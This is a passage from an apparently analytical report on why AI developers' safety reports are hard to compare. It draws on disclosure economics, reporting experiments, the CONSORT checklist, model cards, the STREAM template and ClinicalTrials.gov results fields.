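If a quarter of developers never ran the test, √q is one half and the cut-off is about 33. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no result and would average 50 if tested. Of the other 75, a third (25 developers) scored below 33 and stay silent, and they average about 17. The 50 silent developers therefore average about 33, the same as the cut-off. Customers cannot tell which of them are hiding a bad result and which never ran the test.

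Even a little doubt about whether a developer has run the test allows many poor results to go unreported. If only one developer in 100 has not run it, √q is 0.1 and the cut-off is about 9, so roughly nine developers with poor results can stay silent and be indistinguishable from the one that has nothing to report. Milgrom recognised this weakness in his own model. He noted that his buyer could in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he called this an extreme form of the assumption.

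Smith suggests that Dye's model suits clinical trials, because investors often don't know whether a drug company has a result yet, while costs are a better explanation where managers clearly have the information. Both explanations apply to AI safety testing. A reader can be fairly sure that a large developer tested whether a new model could help with cyberattacks, but not that it ran a particular test or finished it before the launch.

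### When developers choose the measure

Even a developer that discloses freely can choose which result to publish. Suppose a developer runs k tests with independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The average score is then 50, but the developer publishes only the best one.

The chance that all k scores fall below some value x is (x/100) multiplied by itself k times. The best score exceeds x in every other case. Adding up that chance over the whole scale gives the average best score:

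∫₀¹⁰⁰ [1 − (x/100)ᵏ] dx = 100 − 100/(k + 1) = 100k/(k + 1)

If a test score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the true mean is 50, but a developer that runs three tests and publishes only the best will report 75 on average. This is because three random scores divide the scale, on average, into four equal gaps of 25, and the highest score is one gap below the top. With nine tests, the average published score is 90.

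Readers can correct for this if they know how many tests the developer ran. If the best of three scores is 75, the other two could each be anywhere from 0 to 75 and would average 37.5, so the mean of all three would be (75 + 37.5 + 37.5)/3, or 50. Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which a buyer can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. But Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts there are. Readers of a system card rarely know how many tests the developer ran, so they could easily rank a developer that ran nine tests and published the best one above an equally good developer that ran only one.

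The formula overstates the problem for most real tests, because a good model tends to do well on all of them. If the three scores could vary only between 40 and 60, the best would average 55. But a five-point gain can still reverse a close ranking.

This freedom also weakens the pressure that drives unravelling. Customers punish developers that publish nothing, but a developer can avoid this by publishing a long table of results, even if it measures something different from its competitor. A developer may also be unsure how readers would take an unfamiliar figure, such as a 3% rate of unsafe actions. Suijs (2019) models a market in which firms withhold information because they are unsure how investors will respond. A scale that readers already understand would reduce this uncertainty, but no developer can create one alone.

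If outsiders cannot check the figures at all, the incentive to disclose may disappear. A developer that scored 20 could publish 80, so one that scored 80 would gain little from publishing its result. Outright lying is probably rare among companies that sell to large businesses and answer to courts. The more common problem is that outsiders cannot rerun the tests, as Simula's reviewers found.

### Do readers treat silence as bad news?

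The remaining assumption is that readers are sceptical. Suppose that a share n of customers naively treats a silent developer as average, at 50, while the rest correctly work out that it is below the cut-off and value it at T/2. If a developer cares about the average of these valuations, the cut-off satisfies:

T = 50n + (1 − n)T/2, so T = 100n/(1 + n)

With a quarter of customers naive, developers below 20 stay silent. If all customers are naive, everyone below 50 does.

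Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this assumption in the laboratory. One player, the sender, held private information and decided whether to reveal it to another player, the receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be more lenient about silence, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough. When players saw the sender's information after every round, senders gradually moved towards full disclosure.

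Readers of AI safety reports seldom get that kind of feedback. A customer who reads a card that omits a test does not usually find out what the test would have shown. By the time an incident reveals a weakness, the developer may have replaced the model.

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) then tested a subtler way of hiding bad news, in which senders had to tell the truth but could make it hard to read. In the main sessions, 294 participants played 30 rounds with new partners, switching at random between the roles of sender and receiver. In each round, a computer gave the sender a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender chose to report between 1 and 20 figures, and the computer generated positive and negative figures that added up to the secret number. The receiver had 60 seconds to add them up and guess the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned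 more when the guess was high. Both saw the true number after each round.

Senders chose the simplest reports, with five figures or fewer, less than half of the time. If unravelling worked, only a sender whose secret number was 1 would have had any reason to use a long report. More than 72% of senders used at least 15 figures when the number was 1 or 2, and more than 72% used no more than five when it was 9 or 10.

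Long reports led receivers to guess too high. When a report had 15 figures or more, the secret number averaged 3.71 and receivers' guesses averaged 4.22. The overestimate was largest for senders with the lowest numbers, at about 1.2 points when the number was 1. Over the 30 rounds receivers became somewhat more cautious, but senders with low numbers also learned to make their reports more complex. Feedback did not solve the problem of complexity, although it had largely solved the problem of silence in the earlier game.

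Receivers knew what the senders were doing. When the researchers asked them afterwards how senders behaved, their answers implied a guess of only 2.55 for a long report, below the true figure. Their mistakes seem to have come from trusting their own arithmetic too much. In a separate test with four sums of 20 figures each, 42% of participants thought they had got all four right, but only 34% had. The working paper therefore favours overconfidence as the explanation. The abstract of the published version, *Complex Disclosure* (2021), is more cautious and says the mistakes could come from either overconfidence or naivety about senders' strategies.

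An error of half a point on a ten-point scale is not large, and the median guess was correct for every secret number. The participants were also young people doing sums under a time limit, while professional investors and safety researchers can spend days on a report and check one another's work. But the task was easier than reading a system card in one important respect. Every report contained all the information, and the receiver only had to add up the numbers, whereas the reader of a real card must also work out what is missing.

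### Why each developer invests too little in a common measure

Even if every developer is honest and every reader is sceptical, developers could still fail to agree on a common form, because most of the benefit of comparability goes to other people.

*Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) models a related problem, in which two firms' values are linked, so a precise disclosure by one also helps investors value the other. Each firm pays for its own disclosure and ignores the benefit to the other firm. For example, when a company first sells shares to the public, investors work out their price partly from what similar companies have already published. Pfleiderer, quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, described the result as an underproduction of information: "I don't get paid for the benefit I'm creating for someone else."

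Admati and Pfleiderer model how precise each disclosure is, not whether firms use the same measure. But the logic also applies to the choice of measure. Smith makes this link directly in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 4*, noting that a common language has a value that individual firms may not take into account.

If ten developers all report the same test under the same setup, readers can compare 45 pairs of models. The first developer to adopt the test adds no comparisons, the second adds one, the third adds two, and the tenth adds nine. Adoption takes each developer about the same effort, but the early adopters get the least in return, so every developer has a reason to wait for the others. Corona, Huang and Hwang (2024), in *Accounting Uniformity, Comparability, and Resource Allocation Efficiency*, formally describe the same feature in accounting methods, where one firm's adoption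 of the common method makes it more attractive to others. An industry can therefore remain without a common test even if everyone would be better off with one.

However, some developers would not be better off, because a comparison would help the leader win customers from them. A weaker developer may therefore prefer its own test even when the common one is free, and it can always find a respectable reason for the choice.

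A rule imposing one format would not necessarily be an improvement. Admati and Pfleiderer found that requiring a minimum level of precision raises welfare only in some cases. According to the Stanford account, they concluded that a uniform rule across all industries or countries might be worse than no rule. The right amount of disclosure depends on its cost and on how closely the firms are related, and a regulator will rarely know either exactly.

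### Good reasons for reports to differ

Developers also have reasons other than hiding bad results to disclose different things, most obviously that their products differ. A company that sells a chatbot through its own website can block dangerous requests with filters, so customers need to know how well the filters work. If a company lets anyone download its model, users can remove the filters, so a test of the model without them is more informative. If both companies had to report one score, it would describe at least one of the products poorly.

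Accounting researchers have studied the same trade-off. Wu's *Rational Inattention and Social Value of Standardization* notes that a common method can make financial information easier to compare, but that it brings compliance costs and can lose precision by ignoring what is particular to each firm. In the model in *Consistency As a Path to Comparability* (Fang, Iselin and Zhang, 2017), when firms adopt common methods, each report tells readers more about other firms and less about the firm that wrote it. This loss is worse in the model when the firms' underlying business is volatile. AI development is about as volatile as any industry, which is a reason to be wary of copying the timetable of accounting standards.

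Tests also go out of date. ARC-AGI-3 was hard for every model in early July 2026, but by December three companies' models scored close to the maximum with the adapter harness. A regulator that had required this test in the summer would have been collecting nearly identical scores from the leading developers by winter.

Security is another good reason to keep some tests private. A detailed public test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could itself help that person. Publishing the questions also lets them leak into training data, so OpenAI has a sound reason to keep its Bio-Probe experiments private.

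Finally, it can be useful to try several methods before choosing one. Suppose researchers propose four ways of testing whether a model would deceive its developer, and each independently has a 50% chance of being valid. If the industry immediately settles on one, there is a 50% chance that every developer will measure the wrong thing. If it tries all four, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%.

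This argument supports a period of experiment, but not the way developers currently conduct it. Trying four tests helps only if someone can find out which one works, and that requires running several of them on the same models. If one developer's model scores 90 on its own test and another's scores 60 on a different test, nobody can tell from the scores which test is better. Developers could keep their own methods and also run one another's tests on a few shared models, which would preserve the benefit of variety and give the industry a basis for choosing a standard later.

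### Telling good reasons from strategic ones

A developer might drop a test because it is outdated or to hide a poor score. The published table will look much the same either way, so outsiders need other evidence to tell which reason applies.

Running the missing tests would give the most direct evidence of why developers left them out. If the reasons are harmless, the developers' models should do about as well on the omitted tests as on the published ones, after allowing for difficulty. If the models do consistently worse on the omitted tests, selection is the likelier explanation. An outsider can run this comparison only with access to the test and the model, preferably in the version the developer released.

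A test's history also helps show why a developer stopped reporting it. If the test had become too easy, the last published scores should be close to the maximum, and several developers should drop it at about the same time. A developer has more to explain if it drops a test just after falling behind on it, while its competitors still find the test useful. Running the old and new tests side by side once, much as OpenAI did with some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment evaluations, would remove most of the suspicion with little extra work.

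A dated record can show whether a developer chose its measure before or after it saw the results. If a developer lists its tests in advance, with the number of attempts and the rule for reporting them, it cannot later report only the best of nine results without readers noticing. If the list is sensitive, the developer can share it in confidence with a trusted outside body. A developer with real security concerns should be willing to do this, so a refusal would suggest another motive.

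Gaps that mostly favour the developer, like the unannounced weakenings in Zhu's study, are hard to explain by carelessness alone, though they do not prove intent. Developers may also disclose just enough to avoid standing out, which would fit the fact that the largest ones tend to cluster in the middle of transparency rankings.

The length or difficulty of a report is weak evidence that a developer is hiding something. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, observe that managers sometimes use complex disclosures to obscure and sometimes to inform, and they find that complexity does not simply rise or fall with a firm's performance. A system card may be long because the developer wanted to obscure a regression, or because it ran more tests and described them properly. It is more useful to check whether the summary at the front gives a poor result the same prominence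 as a good one.

Companies also publish bad news more often than the simple models can explain. In those models, managers care only about today's share price. Smith's notes on voluntary disclosure suggest that real managers may also want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they stay silent. The same could be true of AI developers. Anthropic published the regressions in Mythos 5 that its critics later quoted, and a company that only wanted to look good would have left them out.

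## Have voluntary templates brought reports closer together?

A template can give reports the same headings and items in the same order, but it does not make anyone fill them in and rarely specifies how to measure the answers. Suppose an industry group published a template for system cards with the line "share of dangerous requests refused". One developer could leave the line blank, another could write that its model refuses most such requests, and a third could report 98% on 200 requests that its own staff wrote. All three could truthfully say they used the template, but a reader still couldn't rank their models.

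Medical journals have had a voluntary template for thirty years, which is long enough for researchers to measure what it changed.

### The CONSORT checklist

CONSORT is a checklist for articles that report randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. An international group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published it in 1996 because many articles left out details that readers needed to judge a trial. By 2012, more than 600 journals had endorsed it. Endorsement ranged from an approving editorial to a rule that authors submit a completed checklist with their manuscript.

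Turner, Shamseer and colleagues' *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. It mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, on 27 measures: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four details about blinding (who knew which treatment a patient was getting) and a total score. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27, but only five of the differences, including the one in total score, were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the review used. The table shows the other four and the two items on which endorsing journals did no better. A ratio of 1.81 means articles in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to report the item adequately.

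| Checklist item | Ratio, endorsing to other journals | 99% confidence interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff were kept from knowing the next patient's treatment (allocation concealment) | 1.81 | 1.25–2.61 | 2,396 |
| How researchers chose the number of patients | 1.61 | 1.13–2.29 | 1,843 |
| How researchers produced the random order | 1.59 | 1.38–1.84 | 2,231 |
| Scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01–1.14 | 513 |
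| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95–1.05 | 638 |
| Which patients could take part | 0.95 | 0.56–1.62 | 683 |

The large gains are all on technical points that an author might not think to mention. CONSORT made little difference to descriptions of the treatment, which almost any author will include without a checklist. This is encouraging for AI, where the missing details that readers most want, such as the number of attempts or the safeguards in force, are also technical points that are easy to leave out.

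But a ratio does not show how common good reporting is. If 20% of articles in other journals describe allocation concealment, a ratio of 1.81 means that only 36% do in endorsing journals. Actual levels were low. In a sample of 616 trials from December 2006, ten years after CONSORT appeared, 75% did not report how they concealed allocation and 47% did not define their main outcome. The comparison is also observational, and journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors or attract better authors, either of which would produce the same pattern. Four of the five reviewers had ties to the CONSORT group, although they acknowledged that reporting remained poor.

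Reporting has continued to improve. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check 21,041 articles against the CONSORT checklist. The average share of items reported rose from 27% before 1990 to 34% in the 1990s and 57% after 2010. CONSORT probably contributed to this rise, but it can't explain improvements before 1996. Across the whole period, 96% of articles gave the scientific background and only 16% described the allocation mechanism. The model checked whether an item was present, not whether it was accurate, and human reviewers rated about 8% of its assessments wrong and another 10% only partly right.

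Authors seem to adopt the visible parts of a template most readily. CONSORT includes a flow diagram showing how many patients entered, left and finished the trial. Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical trial registration and CONSORT adherence in obstetrics and gynecology journals*, found the diagram in 83.5% of 1,234 trials, although only 44% of the journals required authors to follow CONSORT. Their counts imply that, among English-language journals, about 86% of trials had the diagram where the journal required CONSORT and 81% where it did not. Including the diagram has become a custom that depends little on whether the journal requires it. An editor can spot a missing diagram at a glance, but not a missing sentence about how patients were allocated.

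Abstracts show a similar pattern. CONSORT issued a checklist for them in 2008, and *Evaluating the Quality of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trial Abstracts* compares 115 earlier abstracts on diabetic foot disease with 491 later ones. The share with an adequate title rose from 35% to 61%, but the share that adequately described randomisation rose only from 3.5% to 3.7%. The share that mentioned trial registration rose from 3.5% to 23.4%, though the checklist may have contributed little to this, because leading journals had announced in 2004 that they would consider only registered trials.

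The latest version of CONSORT has 30 items. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes new ones on data sharing, conflicts of interest, how researchers assessed harms and handled missing data, and how patients actually received the treatment. Researchers should now also report important changes made after the trial began, including any outcomes they had not planned to measure. This addresses the problem of choosing the best result after seeing them all. But CONSORT still lets researchers choose which outcomes to measure, so two trials can both follow it fully and not be comparable.

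It is too early to know whether the new version has changed what authors write. In at least one journal, reporting changed before the new version was released. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*, an assessment of a Korean nursing journal, found that no trial from 2011 to 2020 reported the items now in the checklist's open science section, while 75% of those from 2021 to 2024 did.

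### Does anyone check the checklist?

Researchers have also run experiments on CONSORT itself, and these are better evidence than comparisons between journals. In Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, authors revising a manuscript got either a checklist customised to their type of trial or only a tool for drawing the flow diagram. Those given the checklist reported 51% of the selected items and the others 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people also misused the tool. The researchers excluded 39% of the manuscripts, mostly because the studies were not randomised trials, and in almost a quarter of the rest the author had picked the wrong version of the checklist or missed the right one.

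Reminding peer reviewers of reporting guidelines did not help either. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed reviewers a list of the ten most important and poorly reported guideline items and asked them to check each one. Published trials in the reminder group reported 69% of the items adequately, against 67% in the control group. In a second experiment, on trial protocols, the figure was about 46% in both groups.

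The one clear success came when an expert did the checking. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on 24 manuscripts at the journal *BMJ Open*. For half of them, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked the manuscript against eight core items and told its authors exactly what was missing. After adjusting for differences in the originals, the revised versions of these manuscripts reported about 1.4 more of the eight items than the others. This was a small experiment with one checker at one journal, and the researchers had to estimate scores for six rejected manuscripts. The result is still plausible, because the authors received a specific request in the journal's decision letter, from an editor who could still reject the paper.

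The journal already required a completed checklist from every author, so the checklist alone had not been enough. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually...* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) helps explain why. The study examined 12 trials from journals that publish authors' checklists. Six used the wrong version of the checklist, and five of the other six had at least one mismatch between the checklist and the article. The researchers suspect that a completed checklist can falsely reassure editors that someone has addressed the reporting issues.

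A strict written policy may not change much either. Cisneros-Barrios, Hernández-Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *EQUATOR reporting guideline use and editorial enforcement in four medical specialties*, rated how firmly 20 journals required CONSORT and similar guidelines, and found no significant correlation with how often authors mentioned using one. Of the three journals with the strictest rating, *JAMA Ophthalmology* had authors citing guidelines even more often than the researchers thought necessary, but the rates at the other two were 17% and 7%. The comparison is weakened because the team read the journals' policies in 2025 but took the articles for 15 of the 20 journals from 2019, and some policies may have been looser when the authors submitted.

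Expert checking also took little time in the *BMJ Open* experiment, an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. A system card is far longer than a journal article, but even several weeks of an expert's time would cost little compared with developing the model.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

The model card, AI's oldest template, has spread almost everywhere, but the contents of the cards still differ. Hugging Face made it a standard file that accompanies a model on its website, with a short header that software can read. Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 of these cards in 2024. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) cite that study, among others, as evidence that sections on bias, risks and limitations remain optional even where a standard template includes them, and that developers often write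 little in them.

Chae and colleagues then looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75% had safety-specific fields. Only 21% had a policy on acceptable use. To measure the cards' depth, they counted words related to risks in a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency. Information security came up in 288 cards; chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256; and harmful bias in 183.

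The depth of a model card depended mainly on who had made the model. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many safety terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in depth (R² < 0.01). If users rewarded developers for fuller safety documentation, or if developers documented their most widely used models more carefully, depth should have risen with downloads. The weak relationship fits the view that readers do not penalise developers enough for omitting safety information to make them disclose it.

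But keyword counts are a crude measure. A card that warns vaguely of "harmful content" can score as well as one that reports a test. All 500 models were also popular, so the study doesn't show whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones. And a developer that copies the same text into dozens of cards will look consistent without having decided separately what to put in each one. Qwen alone accounted for 19% of the sample. Still, the pattern suggests that the template has led companies to publish the same kind of file, but that each company fills it in its own way.

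### Attempts to standardise frontier reports

The most detailed template for dangerous capability tests is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, so it leaves out red-teaming and experiments with human participants. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

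- what danger the test is relevant to, and which result would cause or remove concern
- how many questions it has and how the developer graded them
- which model version the developer tested, with which safeguards and which methods for drawing out its best performance
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- how people did on the same test, or why no human comparison was possible
- what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind and how long it had to study the results before release

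A developer can withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body and publishes that body's statement. This would answer much of the objection that fuller reporting creates security risks.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, treating alternatives such as human and automatic grading as one. Across the three reports, 16 criteria were at least partly met at least once, but no company met nearly that many on any single test. The best result for Opus 4 was 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best for Gemini was 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and only 8 of 22 on another. None of the three companies printed an example question, fully described how it had got the model's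 best performance or stated what would have proved its conclusion wrong.

All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google gave confidence intervals for its score but no human baseline, while the other two gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older model o1. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would therefore have seen no progress in a dangerous skill, although the harder version showed a clear gain.

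These reports predate STREAM, so the results are a baseline, not a measure of adherence. No developer appears to have said publicly that it follows STREAM, and nobody seems to have scored the 2026 cards against it. Even full adherence would have a limited effect on comparability, because the standard covers how developers report tests, not which tests they run. If Anthropic perfectly described its RNA design task and OpenAI did the same for its unpublished experiments, readers would understand both much better but still couldn't compare the scores.

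The Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed in 2023, is broader and much less precise. According to Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a comparison of eight policy frameworks, the code calls for transparency reports with "meaningful information", instructions for use and technical documentation that covers evaluations, limitations, risks and the results of red-teaming. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has since turned the code into a voluntary questionnaire. The shared questions make it easier to find each company's answer on a subject, but companies answer largely in their own words, so the questionnaire standardises the topics they cover more than the figures they report.

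Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, has a template for companies' financial and sustainability reports, *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026). It applies to firms that use AI as well as those that build it. The disclosures should cover the company's whole value chain and build on existing reporting standards to avoid duplication. The organisation had earlier reviewed the formal reports of 50 of the world's largest companies and, in *Companies are using AI more than ever*, called for more consistent and comparable information.

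The recommendations were still a draft open for comment in late September, so there is no adherence to measure yet. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, defend the choice of a separate document by arguing that benchmark scores may help researchers and customers but will mean little to most investors. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it, but the point is sound, because a single template for every reader would probably serve most of them badly. Since the recommendations are for a separate document, they would do little to make system cards comparable even if every company adopted them.

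### Templates as drafts for later rules

The best argument for voluntary templates is that they help regulators decide which fields to make mandatory. Experts can argue over a template's wording and find the unworkable items before anyone faces a penalty. Legislators could use this help, since Partnership on AI's comparison, from about 2024, found that most of the eight frameworks had little detail on what each document should contain or what form it should take.

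A regulator could now turn some of STREAM's criteria into fields, such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the number of runs. Others depend on judgement, such as whether a developer has described its methods "in sufficient detail". Reed and colleagues had two analysts assess most tests separately, then met to settle disagreements and sometimes had to vote. A registry could not automatically accept or reject a report using criteria like these. Trying a voluntary template first lets researchers find such problems before they lead to disputes in court, which is a real point in its favour.

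A voluntary template could delay the mandatory rule it was meant to lead to. Legislators could conclude from completed templates that the industry has solved the problem, much as editors may be reassured by a completed checklist. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The risk doesn't rule out using templates, but it is a reason to check early whether developers fill them in.

A mandate copied from STREAM would also have its largest gap, which is that developers can use different versions of the same test. OpenAI would have had to state clearly that it used the single-answer version of the virology test, but it could have kept using that version while a competitor used the harder one. To make the two scores comparable, a regulator would have to specify the test, the version and the scoring rule in the reporting field itself.

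## What did mandatory fields do for clinical trial records?

Sponsors of clinical trials report to a public registry in set fields, and for many trials they also publish a journal article in their own words. Comparisons of the two accounts are probably the best available evidence on what a mandatory field changes, because both describe the same patients and results.

### How registration became compulsory

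ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, mainly to help people with serious diseases find trials of experimental drugs (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025, *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*). The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication in 2005 (Dechartres, Bond and colleagues, 2016, *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov*). The rule had no legal force, but few researchers want to run a trial that the main journals won't publish. The World Health Organization (WHO) also drew up a minimum set of data that a registry should hold on every trial, including the planned outcomes.

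The US Congress went further in 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), which requires sponsors of the trials it covers to post results as well as register. Sponsors must normally post the results within a year of the trial's completion, whether or not a journal publishes them. The results must include a table describing the patients in each group and a table of values for every primary and secondary outcome, including the results of appropriate statistical tests.

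A federal rule issued in 2016, which took effect in January 2017, added to these requirements. Sponsors must now report every death during the trial, whatever the cause, according to training slides from the National Library of Medicine. They must also upload the trial's full protocol and statistical plan. If the product is new, they can delay reporting the results, but generally for no more than two years after completion.

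Califf and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, estimate that the law applies to fewer than 15% of registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023, and some sponsors it covers don't comply. But many sponsors post results voluntarily, using the same form. Dechartres and colleagues found that nearly half of the 17,536 studies with posted results in June 2015 did not seem to be subject to the law.

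### What a sponsor enters

The table shows the main parts of a results entry, based on *"Basic Results" Data Element Definitions* (2012), a field list from the US National Institutes of Health. The example is an invented trial in which 100 people took a blood pressure drug and 100 took a placebo.

| Part of the entry | What the sponsor had to enter in 2012 | Example (drug; placebo) |
|---|---|---|
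| Participant flow | Number who started and completed | 100 started, 90 completed; 100 started, 85 completed |
| Baseline characteristics | Age and gender | Mean age 61, 52 women; mean age 60, 49 women |
| Outcome measure | Name, time point, unit, number analysed, result and its spread | Change in systolic blood pressure at 12 weeks, in mm Hg: −9 (standard deviation 12), 90 people; −3 (standard deviation 12), 85 people |
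| Serious adverse events | Number affected and number at risk, by type of event and organ system | 4 of 100; 3 of 100 |
| Other adverse events | The same, for events above a frequency threshold of at most 5% | Headache: 12 of 100; 7 of 100 |

The software calculates that 10 people on the drug and 15 on the placebo did not finish. The sponsor may give reasons but must choose them from a list of nine, such as death, loss to follow-up or "other". The form has no section for conclusions, and in 2012 the box for the trial's limitations held only 250 characters.

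The library's *Webinar Posting Summary Results within 30 days* describes two checks on each entry. Software looks for missing or invalid items before the sponsor can submit, and then the library's staff read the entry. The library's *Results Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018) separates major issues, which the sponsor must correct or address, from advisory ones. Reviewers check, for example, that the number of people starting the second stage of a trial matches the number who completed the first. If the sponsor reports scores on a scale, the entry must give the range and state whether a high score is good or bad.

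Sponsors often fail this review at the first attempt. In *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions*, Dobbins, Cox and colleagues found major issues in 240 (67%) of 358 first submissions over four weeks in the summer of 2015. Of the 215 submissions they examined more closely, 40% had an invalid or inconsistent unit of measure, 26% did not explain a scale properly, and 22% had results or conclusions written out in prose. A person has to check whether entries make sense, although software can easily detect missing ones.

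The reviewers do not judge the trial's design and cannot ensure that the figures are true. A sponsor who enters 4 serious adverse events instead of 14 will pass review if the other numbers in the entry are consistent with 4.

### The same trials in fields and in free text

*Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues, 2013) examined 594 eligible trials from a random sample of 600 completed late-stage drug trials that had results in the registry in March 2012. Half had no journal article, so for those trials the registry was probably the only place where most doctors could have found the results.

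The researchers then compared the two accounts of each of the 202 trials that had both. Two reviewers separately extracted the data from each source and settled disagreements by discussion. The last column of the table comes from the July 2012 field list, published four months after the researchers drew their sample.

| Item | Registry entries | Articles | Required field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned to each group | 99% | 95% | Yes |
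| People analysed in each group | 96% | 88% | Yes |
| Spread of the results, where the main outcome was a continuous measure | 96% | 64% | Yes |
| Serious adverse events in each group | 99% | 63% | Yes |
| People lost to follow-up in each group | 66% | 53% | No, but on the list of reasons |
| Number of events, where the main outcome was yes or no | 55% | 66% | No, a percentage was enough |
| People who received the treatment assigned to them | 14% | 40% | No |
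| People assessed for eligibility | 1% | 65% | No |

Sponsors gave each of the four required items in at least 96% of registry entries, more often than in the articles. For the four items without a required field, the share ranged from 1% to 66%, and the articles included three of them more often. Required fields can explain why sponsors reported serious adverse events so often in the registry and the number of people assessed for eligibility so rarely. The law, the sponsors and the library's reviewers can't explain this difference, because they were the same for every item. Journal authors had a separate prompt to report the number assessed for eligibility, since CONSORT's flow diagram starts with it.

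The form also determined how sponsors selected the less serious adverse events. Nearly all registry entries that did not list every event listed the common ones, in line with the 5% threshold, and none listed only those that differed significantly between the groups. Among articles that did not list every event, 15% listed only those with significant differences, which can hide a harm that the trial was too small to confirm.

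The registry had complete information on adverse events for 73% of the trials, compared with 45% for the articles. The gap was smaller for the main result, at 79% compared with 69%. Results also appeared slightly sooner in the registry, a median of 19 months after trial completion compared with 21 months for the articles.

The sample contains only trials whose sponsors had posted results, so it can't show how many sponsors fill in the form. Industry alone funded 85% of the 202 trials that the researchers compared. The reviewers also knew which source they were reading. Riveros and colleagues mostly measured completeness. They could not compare the main result in the two sources for 48% of the trials, often because one source left out a necessary figure. In nine trials the two sources used different analyses. For example, one sponsor gave the patients' final scores in the registry, while the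 article gave the change since the start of the trial. The registry accepted either, so a sponsor could fill in every field and still report a figure that readers could not compare with another.

AI developers would probably respond to a form much as trial sponsors did. If the form required the share of dangerous requests refused but not the number of attempts, most would report only the share.

### What happens when a field becomes mandatory

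The 2016 rule made the table of deaths compulsory. Camasso, Herring and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Completeness of Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials*, compared registry entries and articles for 92 trials on knee replacement. Among trials that started before the rule took effect, 62% of registry entries stated whether any patients had died, compared with 97% among later trials. The rule did not apply to journal articles, where the share rose only from 13% to 22%. The sample is small and covers one area of surgery, but the contrast is large. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* likewise found that all 17 trials completed after the rule took effect had data on deaths in the registry.

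Camasso and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the rule had not significantly improved reporting overall. They scored each trial on seven items they considered mandatory, including the total numbers of serious and other adverse events. But the registry's form requires only the number of people affected. The number of events, which can be higher because one patient can have several, is optional. Sponsors gave a count of serious events in about 47% of entries both before and after the rule. This part of the result is therefore better evidence that sponsors often leave optional fields empty than that the rule failed.

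Sponsors may also fill in an optional field only when it suits them. The 2007 statute called for the results of statistical tests, but in 2012 the statistical analysis section of the registry's form was still optional. Dechartres and colleagues examined 2,823 late-stage trials designed to show that one treatment was better than another. Only half of the entries gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a p-value, which measures how easily chance could have produced the result. Of those that did, 60% had statistically significant results. The researchers could calculate p-values for 929 of the other trials from the figures for each group, and only 37% of these results were significant.

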